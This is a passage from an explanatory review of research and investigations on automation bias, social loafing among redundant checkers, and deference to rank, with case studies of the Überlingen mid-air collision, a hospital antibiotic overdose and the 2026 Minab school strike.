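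Their training did not reduce omission errors, plausibly because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to suspect, while an event that the aid misses produces no message. In the payment case, training might teach the reviewer to question a date that the software recommends, but it would do less to make her ask about a fall that no software has flagged.

The training effect also comes from students who flew soon after their briefing, so it does not show that an annual course would help an employee months later. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since the best-trained crews made fewer errors but still made many.

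This result is good evidence that the pairs did not work as two independent checks, but much weaker evidence that the copilots were useless. Suppose that each student in a pair would have followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions, the average in this experiment, that the two checked independently, and that the pilot acted on every warning from the copilot. The pair would then follow a wrong instruction only when both missed the problem, which would happen 29 per cent of the time, and the pairs would have made about 1.8 commission errors instead of 3.25. Judging by how widely the scores varied, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected such a large improvement, but it could easily have missed an improvement of half an error.

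Skitka also counted errors without recording who looked at which gauge. A copilot might have stopped checking because the pilot was checking too, been busy with the multiplication problems, or noticed the error but failed to say so in time. An organisation would need a different remedy for each.

In a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, professional pilots flew in two-person crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. That makes it harder to attribute the student results to inexperience. But the study had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone, so it could not by itself show how much the second pilot contributed.

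### How hard each person checks

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, a 2016 study by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey at the Technische Universität Berlin, addressed the gap in Skitka's measurements by recording the checks themselves. The 36 participants, all but one of them students, were in charge of a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another and announced its next action. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure, and had to start within five seconds. Meanwhile, the participant was ordering chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and changing the coolant in two tanks.

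Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner and believed that both of them were checking the same diagnoses from neighbouring workstations. A partition stopped them from seeing each other's screens, and the researchers asked them not to talk. The researchers also told them that only the team's performance would count, and that both partners would get the credit if either found an error.

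Over 144 diagnoses, people working alone made 112.28 full checks on average, while those with a partner made 84.56, about a quarter fewer. The gap widened during the roughly 48-minute session because people working alone began to check slightly more and those with partners slightly less. This is social loafing, measured directly through participants' clicks.

Cymek and colleagues then counted every diagnosis that at least one partner had fully checked. The total was 125.00, which was not significantly higher than the number for one person alone. The last row of the table below is calculated from their averages and assumes independent checks.

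| Who checks | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person who has a partner | 85 |
| Both partners combined | 125 |
| Two people who each check as much as someone working alone (calculated) | 137 |

Two people who each independently checked only 85 diagnoses would together cover about 119, and the actual pairs covered slightly more. They fell short of 137 because each partner did less, and there is no sign that both kept skipping the same diagnoses. Based on these averages, loafing removed about half of the improvement that a second person could have brought.

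Cymek and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that loafing can eliminate the benefit of a second person, but their experiment was too small to establish this. A 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the test they report, runs from a pair checking about 6 fewer diagnoses than one person alone to about 31 more, so a second person may have helped a good deal or not at all. The evidence that each partner checked less is much clearer.

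The automated system in this experiment never made a mistake, because Cymek and colleagues wanted participants to learn to trust it, as people do with reliable equipment. They therefore measured how much participants checked rather than whether they detected errors. They cite two earlier Berlin experiments in which people with partners also checked less, which raised the risk of omission errors. Those experiments could not show whether a pair did better than one person, because people working alone checked almost everything, leaving little room for improvement.

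Loafing would have been hard to discover by asking people about it. Participants with a partner knew that they were not solely responsible for monitoring, but they reported feeling about as motivated and liable as people who worked alone, and nothing suggests that they were lying. An insurer that asked its reviewers how conscientious they felt might get similar answers even if they were loafing.

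*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) repeated the comparison in two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who worked in pairs and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team each found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. Other pairs expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Each member checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

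The feedback would come only after the task, so it could not have taught the participants anything while they worked. They seem to have worked harder because they expected somebody to look at their individual results. The loss of effort therefore seems to result from how the work is organised, and it is fairly easy to fix in a laboratory. It is harder to fix at the insurer, which often does not know which errors a reviewer missed. The insurer could instead record whether the reviewer opened the nurse's notes, but opening a file can become as automatic as filling in the logs that Bainbridge described.

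Results from people who already work alone are less consistent. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison came after the fact, and perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, describes another flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias.

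One way to reconcile the pilot study with the Berlin feedback result is that someone flying alone already knows any error will be hers, so telling her she is accountable adds little. Someone working in a pair lacks that certainty, and individual feedback restores it. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, individual feedback helps most in chains where several people sign the same decision.

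Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A medical director who sincerely recalls reading a patient's notes may be making the same mistake. Investigators who rely on interviews alone can therefore overestimate how much people checked.

### When one check follows another

The Berlin pairs worked side by side, but the people in the payment case handle the file in turn. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of inspectors who search for rare defects one after another, notes that most research on shared checking has looked at people working simultaneously. The second person sees the first person's result in a nonblinded check but not in a blinded one.

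A second checker who cannot see the earlier result may still put in less effort because she knows that somebody has already looked. If she can see it, she may also copy it or examine only the parts her colleague marked. The director's check is nonblinded, since the page he receives already shows "criteria met". Hiding that entry until he has formed his own view would stop him from copying it. But he would still not have the patient's notes or more than two minutes to read them, and he would still know that a nurse had seen the case first.

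The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked people to search circuit boards for manufacturing defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had already inspected. Gizmodo reported that people who believed a competent robot had already reviewed the boards spotted fewer defects. This suggests that the insurer's reviewer might check less even if she were the only human in the chain, because the software has already processed the case.

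Missing a defect because the robot did not report it is also an omission error, so social loafing and automation bias can describe the same behaviour. Skitka's students may have been loafing with a machine as their partner, since some said that the aid let them hand over responsibility. The two explanations still suggest different remedies. Individual feedback addresses loafing, while someone who has stopped looking at the gauges may need a display that puts the contrary evidence in front of her.

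*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) hypothesizes that employees take more responsibility for a bad outcome when their partner is an AI system than when it is a colleague. In its first study, people imagined approving loans with one or the other, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Even if people do accept more blame in that situation, they may not check more carefully. They are judging an outcome they already know about, and the Berlin participants who felt as liable as people working alone still checked a quarter fewer diagnoses.

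*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) also relied on self-reports. Pairs of people discussed a problem together with a generative AI agent, and the study varied how prominently the interface presented the agent. In each pair, one participant had strong preferences about the outcome and the other was more flexible. Those with strong preferences reported less loafing in a "Roundtable" layout than in two other layouts, while the flexible participants reported no significant difference. This suggests that interface design can affect how much people leave to an AI, but the effect only just reached statistical significance, and nobody in the study had to find errors in the AI's work.

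Experiments on second opinions are closer to the director's situation. In three preregistered experiments, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, gave people an AI recommendation along with the opinion of a peer or another AI model. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. The pattern was the same whether the second opinion came from a person or a machine. In the payment case, that would mean fewer unsafe discharges but more unnecessary days in care.

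In some cases, participants followed fewer wrong recommendations, without rejecting more correct ones, when they could decide for themselves whether to ask a peer. This is probably because they asked when they were already unsure and didn't ask about recommendations they had good grounds to accept. However, asking had few drawbacks for them. An employee who asks a colleague takes up that colleague's time and admits to being uncertain, perhaps in front of the person who decides on her promotion. She also has to suspect that something is wrong before she asks, and the insurer's reviewer did not suspect anything.

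## Experiments on rank and the willingness to object

A reviewer who suspects something often has to raise it with someone senior. The authority gradient is the difference in rank or standing that makes a junior person less likely to challenge a senior one. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) recounts that investigators named a steep authority gradient in the cockpit as a contributing factor, because the captain had suppressed critical concerns that other crew members raised.

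### Why a junior person stays silent

Someone who doubts a superior's decision may keep quiet because she assumes he knows something she doesn't, because she fears what will happen if she speaks, or because she thinks the decision is his to make. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (Fabre, 2018) describes all three attitudes among first officers, who rank below the captain. The silence looks the same in each case, but showing the night nurse's notes to the insurer's reviewer would help only if the reviewer lacked the information or assumed that the doctor had it. The notes would change nothing if she already knew about the fall and was afraid to contradict the doctor.

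The rule for when an employee overrides, *p* > *Co* / (*Co* + *Cf*), can be extended to cover rank. Believing that the superior knows more lowers *p*, her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Thinking that the decision belongs to him lowers *Cf*, her own loss if a wrong recommendation goes through. Fear of a superior adds a further cost, because contradicting him can be unpleasant even for someone who turns out to be right. Call that cost *D*. Objecting then costs her (1 − *p*) × *Co* + *D* on average, while silence costs her *p* × *Cf*, so she objects only when

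*p* > (*Co* + *D*) / (*Co* + *Cf*).

Suppose *Co* and *Cf* are both 4 units. If *D*, the penalty for contradicting the superior, is zero, she objects once she is more than 50 per cent sure that the recommendation is wrong. If *D* is 2, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure. If *D* is 4, she never objects, even when she is certain, so better information no longer helps.

### Two orders by telephone

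Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience on real hospital wards in 1966. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10. He said that he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medicine on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. The drug was a harmless placebo. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them.

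In interviews soon afterwards, about half of those 21 said they had not noticed the overdose. The rest had noticed it and assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. So the interviews suggest that nurses complied because they failed to check, trusted the doctor's knowledge or feared his reaction. Dr Smith's promise to sign may also have made the decision seem like his, but nobody asked the nurses about responsibility. Because every nurse received the same call, the experiment cannot show how much each of these factors mattered.

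Rank and Jacobson tried a similar call in 1977 and got almost the opposite result.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor none of the nurses had met | Someone using the name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Valium, which they knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody to ask | Free to consult them |
| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

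The familiar drug could account for much of the difference. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise an excessive dose without studying the label, and because she knows what too much of it does, she can less easily assume that the doctor has a good reason. Colleagues could also have helped, by confirming a nurse's doubts or by making her feel less alone in risking the doctor's annoyance. The doctor's familiar name seems a less likely explanation, since it should have made the order more credible, although a nurse may find it easier to question a doctor she knows. Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, so their result can't separate these effects. An experiment that varied the drug and the access to colleagues independently could separate the effects of those two.

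If knowledge of the drug was what mattered, the insurer would need to show the care home manager which facts the doctor used before she could challenge him with confidence. She resembles Rank and Jacobson's nurses in some ways, because she knows the patient and can ask the night nurse. But she doesn't know the insurer's coverage rules, and she can't tell from the letter whether the doctor considered the fall and stopped payment anyway.

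Later simulations produced results between those of the two hospital experiments. Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had an actor playing a senior doctor give 48 teams a wrong drug order while they tried to resuscitate a simulated child. Simply Psychology reports that half of the teams followed the order, and that compliance was associated with weak challenge within the team and a more hierarchical manner from the actor. The teams included several professions, so having colleagues present was not enough to prevent the error.

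Violato and colleagues (2022) studied whether people speak up, rather than whether they follow an order. Fifty-nine students training as paramedics or respiratory therapists watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight challenged him directly. Unexpectedly, students under a heavier mental load challenged him more often. This suggests that busy people may not always be more deferential, though they may still check less.

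Obedience ranged from 11 per cent in Rank and Jacobson's study to 95 per cent in Hofling's, which suggests that the conditions matter a great deal. None of these percentages is a general rate of obedience.

People are also poor judges of how they would behave. Hofling and colleagues described the telephone call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would not have given the drug. This was a different group, mostly students, and they risked nothing by answering a questionnaire, so the comparison doesn't precisely measure the gap between prediction and behaviour. Mazzocco and colleagues (2025) asked 414 adults about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 65 per cent of participants followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest voltage. The adults expected much less obedience than that, and less from themselves than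 from other people. Telling half of them the real figure did not significantly change their predictions about themselves. If an insurer asks its reviewers whether they would stand up to a doctor, their answers will probably overstate their willingness to do so.

### A captain who wants to land

In a French experiment, *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, Fabre and colleagues (2022) recorded what junior pilots thought before and after they knew their superior's opinion. The participants were student pilots who had almost finished their training. There were 17 of them, all men, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*. Each looked at pictures of a flight display in 50 landing situations, ranging from safe to extremely risky, and decided whether to land or to go around, which means abandoning the approach.

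The students first decided alone. Then they met an Air France captain who flew the A380, the largest passenger jet. He arrived in uniform, shook hands firmly and told an invented story about landing safely in bad conditions, then left the room. For each situation, each student then made a private decision, learned what the captain had chosen and made a final decision that the captain would see. The captain chose to land in all but the extremely risky situations.

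One of the researchers reported in The Conversation that the students, when alone, chose to land in 57 per cent of moderately risky situations and 34 per cent of highly risky ones. With the captain, these choices increased by 19 and 15 per cent. The landing rates rose to 76 and 49 per cent if those are percentage points, or to about 68 and 39 per cent if they are relative increases.

The timing of the increases is more informative than their size, because in moderately risky situations students chose to land more often even before they knew the captain's choice. The researchers suggest that the students wanted to look competent. If so, rank can distort a junior person's judgement without any order or threat. At the insurer, a reviewer who knows her director dislikes long stays could approve an early date before he has seen the file.

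In highly risky situations, the increase came only after students learned that the captain wanted to land. Those who saw him as more authoritative changed their decisions more, which the researchers read as a sign that students feared opposing him. Psych Safety reports that the shift was not related to how trustworthy students thought he was (correlation 0.109). But with 17 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the experiment cannot rule out that students deferred because they trusted his judgement.

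All the students decided alone first and with the captain second, so practice or boredom could have changed their choices. This objection is weaker for the highly risky situations, where the change followed the news of the captain's choice. The researchers also deliberately made the difference in status very large. First officers who work with the same captains every month might be less impressed, but they would also have more to lose than the students, whose careers did not depend on the captain's opinion.

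In extremely risky situations, deferring to the captain made the students safer. They chose to land 30 per cent of the time when deciding alone, but insisted on landing in only 8 per cent of cases once they knew that the captain wanted to go around. A rule encouraging junior staff to ignore their superiors would have lost that benefit. The National Academies' *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination* similarly names two kinds of captain who contribute to accidents. One is so autocratic that subordinates withhold critical information, and the other fails to lead at all.

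Behrend and Dehais (2020) came closer to separating knowledge from rank. As Becker and Ayton describe the study, 62 commercial pilots made a simulated landing in a tailwind for which company procedures required a go-around. Only about half went around. Captains and first officers did not differ significantly when they were flying the aircraft themselves, but significantly more captains than first officers started a go-around when they were monitoring another pilot.

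The pattern fits the idea that first officers recognised the danger about as well as captains did but were less willing to take a decision away from the pilot at the controls. If they had known less, they should have done worse in both roles. However, the study was small and could have missed a modest difference in knowledge.

Rank doesn't explain every failure to object. A 2010 study, mentioned in a Flight Safety Foundation article on a review of such research, found captains and first officers equally unlikely to challenge errors. Even a captain may hesitate to correct another pilot, or may not notice the error.

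### What accident records add

The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated many crews whose members failed to correct one another. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that the board had attributed at least partly to crew errors. The data show what happened on real flights, where lives and careers were at stake, but they don't come from an experiment in which rank was varied and other factors were held constant.

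The board identified 302 errors. Seventy of them were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error, and first officers made 54 of those. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. The board had already named 53 of the 70 unchallenged errors as causes of an accident and another 12 as contributing factors.

Crews failed to challenge 28 of 51 errors in tactical decisions, such as continuing an approach that should have been abandoned, but only 11 of 73 errors in following procedures. Captains made all but two of the tactical errors. The NTSB suggested that a first officer might worry that the captain would take a challenge to his decision as a challenge to his authority. Pointing out that the captain had forgotten a switch was easier, because nobody could dispute the correction.

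Another explanation has less to do with rank. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors were failures to act. When a captain should have turned back but hasn't yet, the first officer has no clear moment to speak and may wait, hoping the captain will correct the error. A warning that appears at a fixed point could help with that problem even if the authority gradient stayed the same.

The records could not show whether a first officer had missed the captain's error or noticed it and said nothing, so lack of information cannot be separated from fear as a cause of silence. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position, and some may not have recognised a mistake. The review also includes only flights on which the crew failed, which leaves out any first officer whose objection prevented an accident. The figure of 31 in 37 is therefore weak evidence of how often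 junior pilots speak up.

The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of these accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. The board drew no conclusion from that difference. Becker and Ayton looked at 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020 and again found significantly more with the captain flying. The proportion with the captain flying also rose over those years, even though training that covers speaking up had been mandatory for pilots since 1995.

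When the captain is flying, the first officer has to correct a superior directly, so the result is consistent with an effect of rank. But a captain who is flying also has less attention left for decisions. The NTSB cites a NASA simulation in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when the other pilot was. Accident counts can't show how much of the difference comes from the captain's workload and how much from the first officer's silence.

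Speaking up may also change nothing. Fabre describes First Air flight 6560, which crashed in Arctic Canada in 2011. The first officer noticed that the aircraft was off course, warned the captain repeatedly and suggested going around. The captain, who knew the region much better, thought the nearby magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments and ignored the warnings. Both pilots died. The first officer was right but lacked the effective authority to change the captain's decision. The captain's rank let his mistaken rejection of the instruments stand, so a steep authority gradient can also lead to bad overrides.

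### From human orders to AI recommendations

The hospital experiments and the French cockpit study tested deference to people, so applying their results to AI requires an argument. In the payment chain, the care home manager never deals with the software. If she objects, she is telling the doctor's company that he is wrong. She runs the same risk of offending the company, and has the same sense that coverage is his decision, whether he chose the date himself or copied it from a screen. Because these reasons for silence come from the doctor's endorsement, the source of the recommendation shouldn't matter much.

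Rank plausibly also works in an insurer's office much as it does in an aircraft. According to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich and colleagues (1998) attributed the trouble between captains and first officers to status generalisation, a social process that also shapes influence between men and women and between officers and enlisted soldiers, rather than to personality or missing skill. Some organisations add formal rules to this informal pressure, such as requiring a nurse to get a doctor's consent before overriding an alert.

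One crash had nearly the same structure as the payment case, in that a machine was wrong, a superior relied on it, and a subordinate who knew better stayed silent. *Patient safety in dentistry* recounts that in December 1999, the captain's instruments misled him shortly after Korean Air Cargo flight 8509 took off from London Stansted. Fabre writes that the first officer noticed the captain's error but did nothing for fear of reprisal. The aircraft hit the ground less than a minute after take-off. However, a faulty instrument is not a recommendation, and the first officer's fear is an inference because nobody on board survived.

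The argument is weakest on what the junior person thinks her superior knows. Learning that software proposed the date might make the manager more confident in it, because the software has compared thousands of patients, or less confident, because the software has not examined this one. If people generally defer less to algorithms than to human experts, the hospital and cockpit experiments would overstate the problem.

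Some evidence supports that objection. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. One difference is that participants in the 2015 study had seen the algorithm make mistakes. The manager has probably never seen the insurer's software fail, and may not know it exists.

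Comparisons with newer AI systems don't consistently show people giving AI advice less weight than human advice either. In Lu, Wang and Yin's experiments, second opinions from a peer and from an AI model had the same effect, and in the experiment on news stories, the AI had more influence than any one earlier person. But none of these advisers had power over the person they advised, so the experiments test whether people believe a machine, but not whether they would contradict a boss who agrees with it.

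Software might make it easier to object. A reviewer could tell the director that "the program doesn't read the care home's notes", which blames a vendor for the mistake and is less personal than telling him he has misjudged a patient. In the extended override rule, this would reduce *D*, the downside of contradicting a superior. It would work only if the director had not yet committed himself to the date and the reviewer knew that software had proposed it. A director who had pushed to buy the software might take the remark just as badly.

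An experiment based on the French design could test the argument. Researchers would plant wrong recommendations in some of the files they give reviewers, and include a note in each of those files with the fact that exposes the error. Each reviewer would record a private verdict, learn that somebody else had accepted the recommendation, and then submit a final verdict that this person would see. Researchers would vary whether software or a colleague had made the recommendation, and whether the person who accepted it was the reviewer's director or someone of equal rank. If the argument is right, reviewers should abandon correct private verdicts more often for a director than for an equal, and the difference should be about as large when software made the recommendation as when a colleague did. A much smaller difference for software would mean that people find it easier to contradict a boss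 about a machine's mistake than about a person's.

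## Three investigated failures: a mid-air collision, a drug overdose and a missile strike

Unlike experimenters, who can plant an error and change one condition at a time, investigators of a real failure have a single sequence of events in which many things went wrong together. But the people involved were doing their own jobs, and lives depended on what they did. In 2002, a crew rejected correct automated advice and two aircraft collided. In 2013, hospital staff approved a drug dose about 39 times too large. In 2026, US missiles hit a school that American records still listed as a military site.

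### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were crossing southern Germany at about 36,000 feet. One air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both. They collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on the two planes. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

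Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. It first warns a crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The manoeuvre can fail if either crew does the opposite of what its advisory instructs.

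| Time (UTC) | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | Instructor tells the pilot flying to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | | Descent begins; TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend", and the crew begin to do so about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | | Copilot reports the advice to climb; instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
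| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Instructor acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | | Crew radio that they are in a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS advises a faster climb; copilot reports it again | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev had already started down on the controller's instruction to descend when its crew heard the advisory to "climb". Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. He may have been wavering, but the recorder shows only what he did with the controls. The controller then repeated the instruction, and two seconds later the pilot pushed the column forward again.

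The aircraft collided because both descended, the Tupolev following the controller and the Boeing following TCAS. Either set of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when the aircraft met, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Boeing would have passed below the Tupolev.

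The copilot, who had the least standing in the Tupolev's cockpit, pointed out the conflict by twice reporting the advice to climb. A 40-year-old instructor, who was in command and handled the radio, was supervising the pilot flying, aged 52. The copilot sat behind them and had no duties on that flight. The flight navigator also remarked that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them, which was a good reason to stop descending.

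Rank may have kept the copilot from insisting, but he did speak, and the instructor answered with a reason. The instructor may have assumed that a controller with radar could see the whole situation. He also had some grounds in the rules for following the controller rather than TCAS. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules differently. The BFU still listed the descent against the advisory as an immediate cause.

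The controller did not know that he was contradicting TCAS, because its advisories did not appear on his screen. Only the pilots could have told him about them. The Tupolev's crew never did, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision.

He also lacked information that he should have had. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice on quiet nights that the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, had tolerated for years. He was therefore working at two adjacent workstations on two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen needed his attention at the second. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen, but technicians had switched off the main telephone system and the standby system had a fault. The radar was running in a reduced mode without its usual visual warning of a conflict. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen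 the aircraft converging and were trying to telephone him. The main telephone system was technically working again in the last 48 seconds and recorded three of their calls, but nobody had told him that he could use it.

He then told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead and to their right, when it was on their left. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot answered correctly. The crew had a few seconds to choose between a controller who had made a visible mistake and a device that their manual ranked below him.

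The Boeing's crew had a different clue, since they were on the Tupolev's frequency and could have heard the controller order it to descend. But they were responding to their own alarm, and their copilot was returning from the lavatory. They followed the TCAS instruction almost at once, as required.

The BFU recommended a clear order of priority, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) wrote one into its procedures in 2003. A crew must follow a resolution advisory even if the controller has told them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must also tell the controller, who then stops trying to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over.

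This rule deliberately restricts human override. It makes sense because the advisories are coordinated between the aircraft, the controller cannot see them, and the crew has no time to work out which instruction is based on better information. It would be a poor rule for a system whose advice is often wrong or whose users have hours to check it.

A clear rule does not guarantee compliance either. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), the danger arose partly because a crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions.

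### San Francisco, 2013

In 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and was supposed to take one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening, but he received about 39. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and told the story in *The Overdose* (2015), a series of extracts from his book *The Digital Doctor*.

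Because Pablo weighed only 38.6 kilograms, hospital policy required his doctor to order the drug by weight. Her order of 5 milligrams per kilogram came to 193 milligrams, but each tablet contained 160, so the pharmacist asked her to change the order to match the tablet. She typed 160, but the unit in the order was still milligrams per kilogram, so the computer multiplied 160 by 38.6 and calculated a dose of 6,176 milligrams, or about 38½ tablets.

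The software flagged the overdose, but the doctor dismissed the alert because she had just settled the dose with a pharmacist and was used to alerts that did not matter. The pharmacist also got an alert and dismissed it. He saw 160 on his screen, the number he had asked for. Wachter said in a 2015 talk that they saw the right number and completely missed the wrong variable, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015).

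The pharmacist's review was much less of an independent check on the doctor than it appears. He had supplied the number himself, so when he saw it on the screen, he could conclude only that she had read his message. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) blames "one wrong number" for the overdose, which makes the mistake sound easier to spot than it was. The pharmacist would not have caught it by looking for a wrong number, because the number on the screen matched the one he had sent.

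The order then went to a dispensing robot, which packed the tablets as instructed and put a bar code on each packet. A person counting out 38 tablets by hand might have wondered why. Wachter argues that this error would have been very unlikely with a handwritten order, which would have named only the drug, the number of tablets and how often to take them. Handwritten orders bring other errors, such as misread names and doses, so one case is not enough to tell whether paper is safer. Wachter does not want to return to paper. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows* (2015), an interview, describes him as optimistic that medicine can eventually take full advantage of its technology.

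The nurse was the last person who could stop the overdose, and she had the best evidence of it because she was holding the packets. The number of tablets seemed very large to her. But she was covering on a ward where she did not normally work, the patient had a rare disease that might need an unusual dose, and a doctor and a pharmacist had both approved the order. When she scanned the bar code, the computer confirmed that the drug and the amount were right.

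The scan compared the packets with the order, so it would have reported a match even for an absurd order, provided that the robot had packed what the order specified. If she had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the order was wrong, the scan should not have changed her estimate. Instead, it reassured her. A bar-code scan can catch a nurse picking up the wrong packet but not a doctor ordering the wrong dose, and a green tick on a screen does not indicate that limit.

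Pablo swallowed every tablet. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. In WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Wachter recalls asking the nurse what she had been thinking. She answered, "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", and then began to cry.

The nurse resembles Carla in the cascade model, but her own evidence, half a cup of tablets for one dose of an ordinary antibiotic, was far stronger than Carla's private impression. The two approvals she relied on were also weaker than they looked, since both rested on a glance at the number 160, but she could not have known this. She could have telephoned the pharmacist, which would have been a much smaller step than refusing to give the drug and would very probably have exposed the mistake.

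Septra was a familiar drug, but that did not protect Pablo, whereas familiarity with Valium may have protected patients in Rank and Jacobson's experiment. One difference is that the nurses in the experiment could ask their colleagues, while Pablo's nurse appeared to have her answer already from the computer.

A hard limit in the software would have stopped the order regardless of anyone's judgment. But patients with rare diseases sometimes need unusual doses, and a limit low enough to catch moderate errors would also block some correct orders. A limit set at, say, ten times the normal dose would largely avoid this problem.

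### Minab, 2026

According to a UN fact-finding mission, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children. The mission also found reasonable grounds to classify the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object.

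Other counts differ. A letter to the Pentagon that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July cites reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in total. Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present that as a final count.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. It had given no official cause for the strike as of 22 November 2026, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item based on reporting by The Atlantic. Almost everything publicly known about the American side of the decision therefore comes from journalists' sources, most of them anonymous.

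The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026, the school had its own website and was active on social media, but the main American target database still listed the site as military.

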